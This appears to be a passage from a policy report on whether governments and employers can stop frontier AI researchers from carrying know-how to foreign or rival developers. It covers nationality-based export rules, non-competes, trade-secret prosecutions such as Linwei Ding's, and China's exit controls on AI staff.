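| Part 810 | Anyone subject to US jurisdiction | No time limit | 10 years, or life with intent to aid a foreign nation | Rare; two years in prison for Ho |
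| US intelligence staff | Former holders of designated posts | 30 months; permanent for six countries | 5 years | No publicly known prosecution; the Raven case used older laws |
| Australian defence staff | Former staff; other citizens and permanent residents who give military training | Varies by job for former staff; no limit for training | 20 years | First charge in April 2026 |

### A treaty duty to regulate nationals

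The United States and Australia chose to pass these laws, but the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its members to pass one. Article VII requires each member to make it a crime for anyone on its territory to do what the treaty forbids states to do, and to extend that law to acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality". The treaty also forbids helping anyone else to make chemical weapons, so a chemist from a member state who advises a foreign weapons programme should be committing a crime under that state's law. Members must give one another legal assistance in such cases.

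More than 190 states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which leaves a chemist very few places where work on such weapons is legal. An AI agreement with fewer members would leave researchers more countries to choose from. Duties on nationals would then matter more, because a researcher's home country might be the only one willing to prosecute. They would also be harder to enforce, because the evidence would be in a country with no obligation to help.

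### What these models would mean for the four founders

Suppose the founders set up in a country outside an AI agreement that the United States, India and China have all joined. Current American law would do little to stop them. Under the US-person rule, the two US citizens and the Indian founder could train a frontier model for ordinary customers without a licence. All three would need a licence if they knowingly took work that would help Chinese or Russian military intelligence, and the Bureau would presume that it should refuse. It could also warn them individually in writing that they needed a licence. The Indian founder would be free of the rule after losing US permanent residence, and the Chinese founder would already be free of it.

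Congress could write an AI rule like Part 810, requiring permission to help with frontier development outside approved countries. It would cover the two citizens as long as they remained citizens, no matter how they learned their skills. In practice it would not restrain the Chinese founder, who would be a foreigner working in a foreign country.

A rule modelled on the one for intelligence staff could cover all four, because it would depend on the jobs they had held. If they resigned in January 2027, a 30-month ban would last until July 2029. But the existing wording would not be enough, because both the American intelligence law and the main Australian restriction concern work for foreign governments or companies tied to them, and the founders would be working for their own private company. If a foreign state's investment fund had supplied most of their $2 billion, the American wording might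 apply, but only to work related to security.

Intelligence officers also know about the restriction when they accept the post. To be fair to AI researchers, a government would have to tell them about it before they took a sensitive job at a covered developer. Imposing the ban on people who had already resigned would be much harder to justify. The Australian practice of setting a separate restriction period for each job would suit AI well, since an engineer's knowledge of this year's training method may have little value in three years.

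If the agreement had a clause like Article VII, India and China would have to apply their criminal law to their nationals abroad. All four founders would then be breaking the law of a member state. Enforcing the clause would depend on China being willing to prosecute a Chinese researcher for work that an American company might also have wanted to keep from China.

### Finding out what people do abroad

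Investigators learned about Project Raven because discontented employees, campaign groups and journalists began to expose it in 2017, and nine former members spoke to Reuters. A small company whose founders own most of the shares and trust one another would have fewer people with a reason to expose its work.

The four founders could not easily hide the company, because they have raised $2 billion, they need to recruit, and former colleagues would notice where they had gone. It would be much harder to discover what they tell their engineers. A government could therefore enforce a ban on working for certain developers more easily than a ban on sharing certain methods.

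Under the American intelligence law, prosecutors can charge someone for deliberately hiding a job without proving what secrets they used in it. A similar reporting duty for senior AI researchers would give prosecutors the same option and help officials know where to look, and it would restrict researchers less than a ban.

Even with good evidence, a government has to get hold of the offender. The country where the founders live might refuse to extradite them, particularly if it had invited them. After A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands for Pakistan, a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempting to obtain secret information. An appeal court overturned the conviction because the authorities had not served the summons properly, and Khan never went to prison in the Netherlands.

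### Changing nationality

A person can escape a nationality rule by giving up the nationality. AMEC's 2024 annual report listed Gerald Yin as a Chinese national, while earlier reports listed him as American. One of the three men in the Raven case was also a former US citizen by the time of the settlement, according to Fox Business' *DOJ*. He still had to settle, because renouncing citizenship does not cancel liability for earlier conduct.

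Giving up citizenship is a serious step, and the founders would need another country to accept them. A host government that wanted their skills could quickly offer them passports. Permanent residents have less to give up, and the Indian founder would still have an Indian passport.

Rules based on past employment are harder to escape this way, but not impossible. Australia's law applies to work done wholly abroad only if the person is an Australian citizen or resident at the time. A former Australian officer who had emigrated and changed nationality could therefore work abroad for a foreign army without committing this offence.

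Many researchers are never nationals of the country where they learned their skills. Khan was Pakistani when he worked on Dutch centrifuges, so a law for Dutch nationals would not have applied to him. A rule for US persons would likewise stop applying to most foreign researchers once they left American AI companies and went home.

### What kind of help would the law forbid?

Part 810 can name the activities it controls because few people enrich uranium for anything other than reactor fuel or weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates ordinary chemicals by purpose. It allows people to make a toxic chemical for industry, in a quantity suited to that use, but not as a weapon.

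Neither approach works well for AI. The same work on making training more efficient can help either a company that reads medical scans or one that is building a frontier model, and both companies may have the same purpose, to sell a useful product. When the chip rule used a word as broad as "support", people resigned from jobs that the Bureau may not have meant to forbid, and the Bureau then had to clarify the rule.

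Legislators could define the offence by project. For example, a national might need permission to work on a training run above 10^26 operations in a country outside the agreement. Such a rule is fairly clear and would not affect most people who use AI in their work. But it would not cover the months that the founders could spend developing methods on a few chips before any such run.

Defining it by employer would close this gap. The government could publish a list of foreign developers and require its nationals to get permission before joining or advising one. The founders and a court could then tell whether the rule applied. But the rule would also restrict people who do harmless work for those developers, including researchers trying to make their models safer. The government could give such researchers permits, as the Energy Department allows some nuclear safety assistance under simpler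 procedures.

### Deterring people without catching them

A law can change behaviour even if the state catches few offenders. Americans left Chinese chip companies in 2022 before anyone had been prosecuted under the new rule, and YMTC asked its American employees to go. Someone who breaks such a law cannot safely visit their parents in the United States, sell a house there or take a flight that stops in a country with an extradition treaty. That risk lasts for years, and a well-paid researcher with other offers may decide the job is not worth it.

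The US-person rule on weapons also treats financing as a form of support. An AI rule that did the same would make American investors reluctant to fund the founders' foreign company, and investors are easier to find and fine than scientists. Without the $2 billion, the founders could not buy the computing power that makes their know-how valuable.

The resignations are good evidence that a threat can work quickly, but they coincided with new limits on equipment, and nobody yet knew how far the rule went. They are also weak evidence about people who intend to leave for good. Yin had a company and a career in China, and a nationality available to him there. The Chinese founder in the Californian example might mind losing access to America much less than the two citizens would, and may be the one whom a rival government most wants to hire.

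A lifelong requirement for citizens to get permission for AI work abroad would also discourage some foreign researchers from becoming American. Some stay in the United States because they hope for citizenship, and those who decided against it would remain free to take their skills home.

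## Can employers keep researchers from taking their skills to a rival?

An employer can try to keep its researchers by contract, whether they are leaving for another country or for a company in the same city. How well this works depends mostly on where they are employed. In London the four founders might have to wait a year after resigning before they could open their company. In California they could open it within days, as long as they took no files and kept their old employer's secrets.

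### Contracts, notice periods and shares

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a rival for a time after leaving. A long notice period has much the same effect. British employers often put senior staff who resign on "garden leave", staying at home on full pay until their notice runs out. They are still employees, so they cannot start work elsewhere.

A confidentiality agreement lets a researcher take any job but forbids them to reveal or use certain information. Trade-secret law can impose a similar duty on someone who has signed nothing.

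Retention pay makes leaving expensive without forbidding it. A company typically grants shares that an employee comes to own over several years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the shares they don't yet own.

| Tool | Effect on a researcher who resigns | California | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compete clause | Cannot join a rival for a set time | Void, except for people who sell a business | Valid if reasonable |
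| Paid notice | Stays on the payroll until the notice ends | Rare, because staff can usually quit at once | Common for senior staff |
| Confidentiality agreement | Can take any job but cannot use or reveal certain information | Valid | Valid |
| Retention pay | Gives up shares or bonuses not yet earned | Common | Common |

A rival can outbid an employer's retention pay. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had brought back through its 2024 deal with Character.AI, left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years later. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had an advantage in bidding for researchers because neither had yet gone public and their shares might rise further than Google's.

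### California's ban and the failed federal rule

California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872. Its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from a lawful profession, trade or business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court declined to make an exception for narrow restraints, and since 2024 the code has voided these clauses wherever they were signed. The main exception covers people who sell a business. A large developer can therefore enforce a non-compete against a founder whose start-up it buys, but not against its ordinary researchers.

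In April 2024, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a similar ban for the whole country, covering nearly all non-competes, but a federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect. The Commission dropped its appeal in September 2025 and now challenges individual employers' clauses case by case. State law therefore decides whether a clause binds a researcher, and most of the leading American AI developers have their headquarters in California.

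### British practice and Google DeepMind

British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. According to Fortune (2025), Google DeepMind, which is based in London, uses clauses of six to 12 months to keep some AI researchers from joining rivals, and pays them while they wait. That is a long wait in a field where a leading model can be out of date within months.

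Successive governments have considered reform. The Conservatives announced a three-month limit in 2023 but did not enact it before losing office the next year, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). In November 2025 the Department for Business and Trade asked for views on several options, including a time limit and a ban. One version of the ban would cover only people earning below a threshold, perhaps £125,140 a year, according to Global Workplace Insider (2025). The Competition and Markets Authority favoured a ban of that kind, with a time limit for higher earners. Senior AI researchers would still face restraints under its plan because they earn far more than the threshold.

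On October 9, 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation to stop non-competes being a "drag on innovation" (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). AI companies had helped put the subject on the agenda. The previous month, Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, had published an open letter in which 20 founders called for an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave, according to the Ukrainian report *Great Britain plans to scrap non-compete rules* (Sizov, 2026).

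Finance and consulting lobby groups want the government to reform non-compete clauses instead of abolishing them, according to *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (Ingham, 2026). A ban might also achieve little by itself, since Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to lengthen garden leave instead. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will also look at long notice periods, but Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* found little detail in the October Budget about what the government would do.

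### Where a secret ends and skill begins

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it. A company that sues must show that someone acquired the secret improperly, or disclosed or used it without permission. The Act does not prohibit a rival from working out the same method independently.

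Researchers can take general skills to a rival, such as the ability to spot early that a training run is going wrong. But the exact settings their old employer used for an unreleased model may be a trade secret, even if the researcher has only memorised them, because many American courts treat memorised secrets like written ones. The English Court of Appeal drew a similar line in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), holding that a former employee must keep trade secrets but may use less sensitive information that has become part of their own skill and knowledge.

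The founders' memory of failed experiments is harder to classify. According to the official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, a trade secret can be negative information, such as costly research proving that a process will not work. The founders may therefore have a duty not to use what they know about their old employer's failures. But the employer could hardly prove a breach, since the only sign would be experiments that the new company never ran.

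An employer might prefer to stop the researcher from taking the job at all. Some state courts have allowed this on the theory that a person in a similar post will inevitably use what they know. California's courts reject the theory. The federal statute also forbids orders that stop someone from taking a job. Any conditions a court puts on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows.

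### Linwei Ding and the copied files

Trade-secret law works best against people who copy documents. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large models. While still at Google, he founded Zhisuan, a company in China. Prosecutors said the company's documents showed plans to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform.

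Ding's lawyer argued that the files were not trade secrets and that Ding had never used, shared or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

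Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

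On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, which was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and $25,000 according to Business Today. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

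Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, so the sentence was light, and it came more than four years after the first upload. The prosecution also depended on records of what Ding had copied. If he had instead remembered how Google's platform worked and built another from memory, prosecutors would have had no uploads to use as evidence.

### xAI's suits over departing staff

Elon Musk's company xAI tried to hold OpenAI responsible for hiring its staff. Eight engineers and executives left xAI in the summer of 2025, and nearly all went to OpenAI, according to Courthouse News. xAI first sued one former engineer, Xuechen Li, and won a temporary order keeping him from generative AI work at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI that September.

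Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" but only to eight people who had left at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She held that possessing a trade secret is not enough to count as misappropriating it. xAI could amend its complaint, and it asked for six months to investigate further. OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees, and Lin refused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

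xAI's next version claimed that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets about its chatbot, Grok. On June 15 Lin dismissed that version too, this time with prejudice, so xAI cannot bring the claim again in her court (Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). She reasoned that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains. Sarah Tishler, a litigator whose comments the law firm Beck Reed Riden published, said that even suspicious timing and downloaded files are not enough on their own. xAI had to show that OpenAI received the secrets and used them.

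The four founders would have less protection than OpenAI had, because a large company can say that it never learned what a recruit knew, and a company of four can hardly say that about its founders. Their old employer would still have to prove that they had used a particular secret, but it might sue anyway, since even a losing suit could frighten investors.

### What happened when Michigan began enforcing non-competes

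States that enforce non-competes differ from those that don't in many other ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the clauses by comparing the two groups. A change in Michigan law allowed a better test. The state had banned non-competes since 1905, but a new antitrust law repealed the ban in 1985, apparently without legislators noticing. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patents to track inventors' moves between employers before and after the repeal. They compared Michigan with ten states that still did not enforce non-competes, including California, Connecticut, Minnesota and Washington.

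After the change, inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by 8.1% relative to the other states. The fall was about twice as large for inventors who specialised in a narrow field or whose skills were specific to their company. Patents show a move only if the inventor patents something again at the new employer, so this method would miss someone who left to start a company that patented nothing.

In *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh found that Michigan's change to its non-compete law also drove inventors to states that did not enforce non-competes. The effect was stronger among inventors who collaborated more and whose work had more impact.

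Ronald Gilson (1999) had argued that California benefited from the same process. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, he tried to explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so know-how tended to stay inside its companies. Californian engineers carried it from one company to the next, and each company lost some secrets but learned from everyone else's. California law imposed this exchange on companies, each of which would rather have hired its rivals' staff and kept its own.

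Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006) that college-educated men in California's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters in other states. They found no such difference in other industries, although California's ban on noncompete agreements covers those too. The ban probably allows people to move but doesn't make them want to.

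The Michigan study is unusually relevant to AI regulation because Michigan had banned the clauses and then began to enforce them, as California would if it required AI developers to use them. AI researchers are specialists, so the effect on them might be nearer 16% than 8%. It could also be smaller, because investors will pay a famous researcher to sit out a year, an option few Michigan inventors had. An average for thousands of inventors is also a poor guide to what four very valuable people will do.

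The finding about inventors leaving the state is more worrying for an AI agreement. If member countries imposed restraints and others did not, the best researchers might be the most likely to leave. Moving to another country is harder than moving from Detroit to San Jose, but the rewards in AI are much larger.

### How often researchers leave the leading developers

In August 2026 Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to count moves among 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two. In 2025 Meta hired 3 people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic hired 22.

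These ratios partly measure growth. If a company of 100 loses ten people and grows to 200, it has hired 11 people for each departure. If it loses ten and grows to 110, it has hired two. Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year since 2022 and DeepMind's by 27%, so the gap between their ratios is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, measured retention more directly in 2025 and estimated that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

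DeepMind's long restraints have not stopped its staff from leaving, although more might have left otherwise. About 60% of those who left in the year to August 2026 joined another leading developer (25% Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI), where an entity-based rule would probably still cover their work. The other 40% include people who founded companies, such as David Silver, whose London start-up Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in its first round.

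### Should a licence require restraints?

A regulator could make restraints on departing researchers a condition of a developer's licence. For example, a covered developer might have to keep its senior researchers on full pay for a year after they resign and bar them from joining or founding an uncovered developer during that year.

The main benefit of a waiting period would be delay. If the four founders had to wait from January 2027 to January 2028 and then needed the same nine months to prepare, they would start their first large training run in October 2028 instead of October 2027. By then, much of what they remembered might be out of date. DeepMind reportedly embargoes some strategically sensitive papers for six months, which suggests that it values even a short head start. A waiting period would also protect secrets that a court cannot, since nobody would have to prove what the founders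 remembered, and it would give officials a year to find out about the new company.

But the delay would apply only to researchers the state could enforce it against, and the Michigan evidence suggests that some would leave to avoid it. California would also have to change a law it has had for more than 150 years, unless Congress overrode it.

A company enforces a non-compete to protect its own interests, which may differ from the regulator's. It might release researchers to a start-up it had invested in (Alphabet, for example, has invested in Discovery Loop) and hold back those who planned to compete with it. The regulator would need to decide for itself who could leave early.

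If the restriction applied only to moves to uncovered developers, large companies could still compete for one another's staff, and those moves do little harm to an entity-based rule. But the whole burden would fall on start-ups. Established developers would gain a year's protection from the competitors most likely to know their weaknesses, and researchers who wanted to work differently would have to choose among the existing companies.

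### Leaving as a check on an employer

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can respond to a failing organisation by leaving or complaining, and that managers listen to complaints more carefully when the people complaining could leave. A safety researcher who can join a rival next week is in a stronger position to object to a rushed release than one who would have to wait a year before joining.

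Anthropic is the most important example. California law let its founders start work on it as soon as they left OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who led the group, has said they wanted leaders they could trust on safety, and that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision from inside. OpenAI gave a milder account when it announced his departure in December 2020, saying that he had always shared its goal of responsible AI and that the group planned a project focused more on research than on products.

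In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied more capable models to stricter safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic's example may have influenced them, though governments were asking for such policies at the same time. Anthropic also joined the race to build the most capable models. People disagree about whether its founding made AI safer overall, but a regulator that required a year's wait would be betting that the next such company would do more harm than good.

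Individual departures are a weaker check. Fortune reported that Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 after criticising OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he tried to stop Google from signing an AI contract with the Pentagon and resigned after Google signed it anyway. Losing one researcher does not hurt a large company much unless others follow or the public learns why they left.

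A restraint could do more damage when the employer ends the job. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

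Whichever account is right, a compulsory non-compete would have kept all three out of much of their field for a year because of OpenAI's decision. Any licence condition should therefore lapse when a company dismisses someone.

Contracts can also weaken this check by keeping people quiet after they leave. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms that put former staff at risk of losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that DeepMind staff are now contesting a lifelong ban on criticism in their contracts, which they say could silence warnings about AI risks. Google says it does not apply the ban to former employees and has changed the contracts of new ones, but Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that the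 older contracts remain in dispute. British law already voids terms that prevent legally protected whistleblowing, but researchers may still stay silent if they cannot tell whether the law would protect what they want to say.

A general non-compete would be a poor licence condition. It would delay researchers' moves to rivals by perhaps a year, but it would also shield the largest developers from competition and make their safety staff easier to ignore. A regulator could protect secrets with less harm by requiring developers to limit who can see their most sensitive methods and to keep records of that access. For the few people with the widest access, it might also require three months' paid notice before they join a developer the rules don't cover. It could also forbid contract terms that stop former staff from talking about safety.

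## Can a state stop AI researchers from leaving the country?

A government that struggles to enforce its rules on researchers abroad can try to stop them from leaving with exit controls, which require people to get permission before travelling abroad or emigrating. China has begun to apply these controls to some AI researchers, and during the Cold War both the United States and the Soviet Union kept scientists in the country against their will. Some of those scientists waited years to leave, but many eventually did, and they had good reason to resent the state that had held them.

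### China's restrictions on travel

Most of the evidence about China's travel restrictions comes from journalists' unnamed sources. The government has published related rules, but none includes the approval requirement that the journalists describe.

| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Advice to leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States | Unnamed sources |
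| March 2025 | DeepSeek's parent company holds key employees' passports | Unnamed sources |
| March 2026 | Two founders of the start-up Manus may not leave China | Unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | Some AI staff at private firms need approval for foreign trips | Unnamed sources |
| July 1, 2026 | Investors may not send staff abroad to transfer banned technology | Published regulation |
| September 15, 2026 | Ministries can bar people who break technology export rules from leaving | Published regulation |
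| September 2026 | Some researchers' and executives' families also need approval | Unnamed sources |
| October 16, 2026 | Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Published draft |

In February 2025, Chinese officials advised AI leaders to avoid travelling to the US but did not ban them from going. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that a foreign government would detain them as a bargaining chip, according to Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at America's request in 2018. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* reports that those who travelled had to give a detailed account of their contacts when they came home. The warnings, first reported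 by the Wall Street Journal, came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek is based, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*.

The technology news site The Information reported, according to NDTV, that DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of important research staff so that they could not go abroad without approval. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government was behind this, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates these events to 2026, but other outlets had reported them in March 2025.

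Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, distinguish an employer's keeping of travel documents from an exit ban, which a state authority imposes and border officers enforce. A researcher without a passport cannot leave in either case, but if the employer acted alone, there is no official decision to appeal.

In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had told some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), ThePrint's copy of the full report, says the authorities choose people for their importance to the country and not just for their seniority or employer. Previously, some engineers had to report foreign trips but did not necessarily need permission. China has long restricted travel by nuclear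 scientists and the heads of state-owned companies, but extending such restrictions to private firms was new. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026).

In September Bloomberg reported that the husbands, wives and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to leave the country, even for short trips. According to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, Bloomberg cautioned that this was not a blanket ban and might not apply to every restricted person's family. Relatives who stay at home give a traveller a strong reason to return, which may be why officials included them.

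### What the published rules cover

China's outbound-investment regulation took effect on July 1, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Article 13 bars Chinese investors from using a foreign investment to export banned technology and requires authorisation for restricted technology, as Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* explains. Transfers under the regulation include sending technical staff abroad, arranging for people to work there, and providing technical guidance or training across borders. "Investors" include individual residents of China, according to the translation in Sinocism's *State Council Regulations on Outbound Investment*.

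A researcher in Beijing who put money into a foreign start-up and moved there to explain a controlled method could therefore break this rule. The rule probably would not apply to someone who only took a job with a foreign company, because they would not be investing.

The exit and entry regulation is more direct. The State Council issued it on July 22 (Mok, *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*, 2026), and it took effect on September 15. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger "national industrial security or technological security" (translated in Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision,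 unless doing so might affect national security. That exception could easily cover many cases about sensitive technology.

Song and Guan stress that officials can impose this ban only for a violation, not merely because of a person's job or employer. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that such offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). Song and Guan also note that the ban has no fixed length, whereas the regulation's other exit bans last six months to three years. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese consultancy, had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the technology ban by November 6.

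The commerce ministry's October draft could make that ban much more important for AI, because it proposes controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and that the ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026), exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Once a method is on the list, a researcher who explains it to a foreign company without permission commits a violation that can lead to an exit ban.

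These rules all apply only when someone transfers technology or commits an offence, while the approval requirement Bloomberg describes applies to people who have done nothing wrong. Its legal basis may be the Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012, which lets ministries stop citizens from leaving if their departure might endanger national security or interests. If so, officials did not need the new regulation, which serves mainly to warn people what may happen if they share know-how.

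### The founders of Manus

Manus, a company that makes AI agents, started in China and moved to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy the company, in a deal worth about $2 billion. On March 25, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules, and told them they could not leave the country. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the matter, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* reported that the two could still travel within China.

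No official has confirmed the ban. A foreign ministry spokesman said the next day that he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban Involving Manus* (2026). The report is plausible because China routinely stops people from leaving when it may investigate them (Fortune, 2026), and because the government ordered Meta in April to undo the purchase.

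The case resembles the variant in which the four founders set up abroad. Xiao and Ji lived in Singapore and their company was headquartered there, but officials could still stop them from leaving once they went back for a meeting. An exit control can therefore affect people who have already left, as long as they have business or parents at home, and it gives other founders abroad a good reason not to return for such meetings.

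### How many researchers move between countries?

Three studies track leading AI researchers' moves between countries. All three identify researchers through published papers, so they miss those whose employers keep their work secret.

The *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), by the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of these researchers working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%, while the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%. The share working outside their country of origin, defined as the country of their first degree, fell from 55% to 42%. A single conference is a narrow sample, and some of the change may reflect who chose to submit papers. The data also predate the boom that followed ChatGPT.

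The Carnegie Endowment's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) tracked 100 researchers of Chinese origin from MacroPolo's 2019 sample who were then at American universities or companies. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions. The group is small, and most of them built their careers before either country introduced its current controls.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, Hoover Institution, 2025) traces the affiliations of about 200 researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had been at an American institution at some point. These figures cover one unusually successful company, and affiliations on papers can miss jobs at companies that publish little.

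The Next Web also reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. The article doesn't define "talent" or describe a sample, so the figure is hard to compare with the others.

The studies suggest that many researchers move abroad as students, before they know any company's secrets, and then tend to settle. Exit controls on experienced staff would therefore stop fewer people than the public debate implies. China also cannot use exit controls to bring back the 87 researchers who stayed in America, and such controls may deter them from visiting.

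Senior people do sometimes move the other way, from Western AI companies to Chinese ones. Yonghui Wu left Google for ByteDance in early 2025, and Tencent appointed Shunyu Yao, formerly of OpenAI, as its chief AI scientist later that year. Alexander Yen is therefore wrong to write, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, that no high-profile move of this kind has been publicly reported. Two moves don't make a trend, but Liang Mong-song's career suggests that one experienced leader may matter a good deal.

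### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this right only by law and only when necessary for one of a few purposes, including national security and public order. The restriction must also be consistent with the treaty's other rights.

The Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the treaty, explained the test in General Comment 27 (1999). A restriction must protect the interest at stake, use the least intrusive means of doing so, and be proportionate. The law must set precise criteria and not give officials unlimited discretion. The Committee said a state fails the test if it stops someone from leaving "merely" because they hold state secrets. Unlike the treaty, general comments do not bind states, but courts and lawyers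 give them considerable weight.

The word "merely" allows for exceptions. A government might meet the test if it had evidence that a particular researcher was about to give a dangerous method to a weapons programme, and no milder measure would work. Barring every senior researcher at a covered developer from leaving would be much harder to justify, since most would be going on holiday or to an ordinary job. The secrets would also usually belong to a company, not the state.

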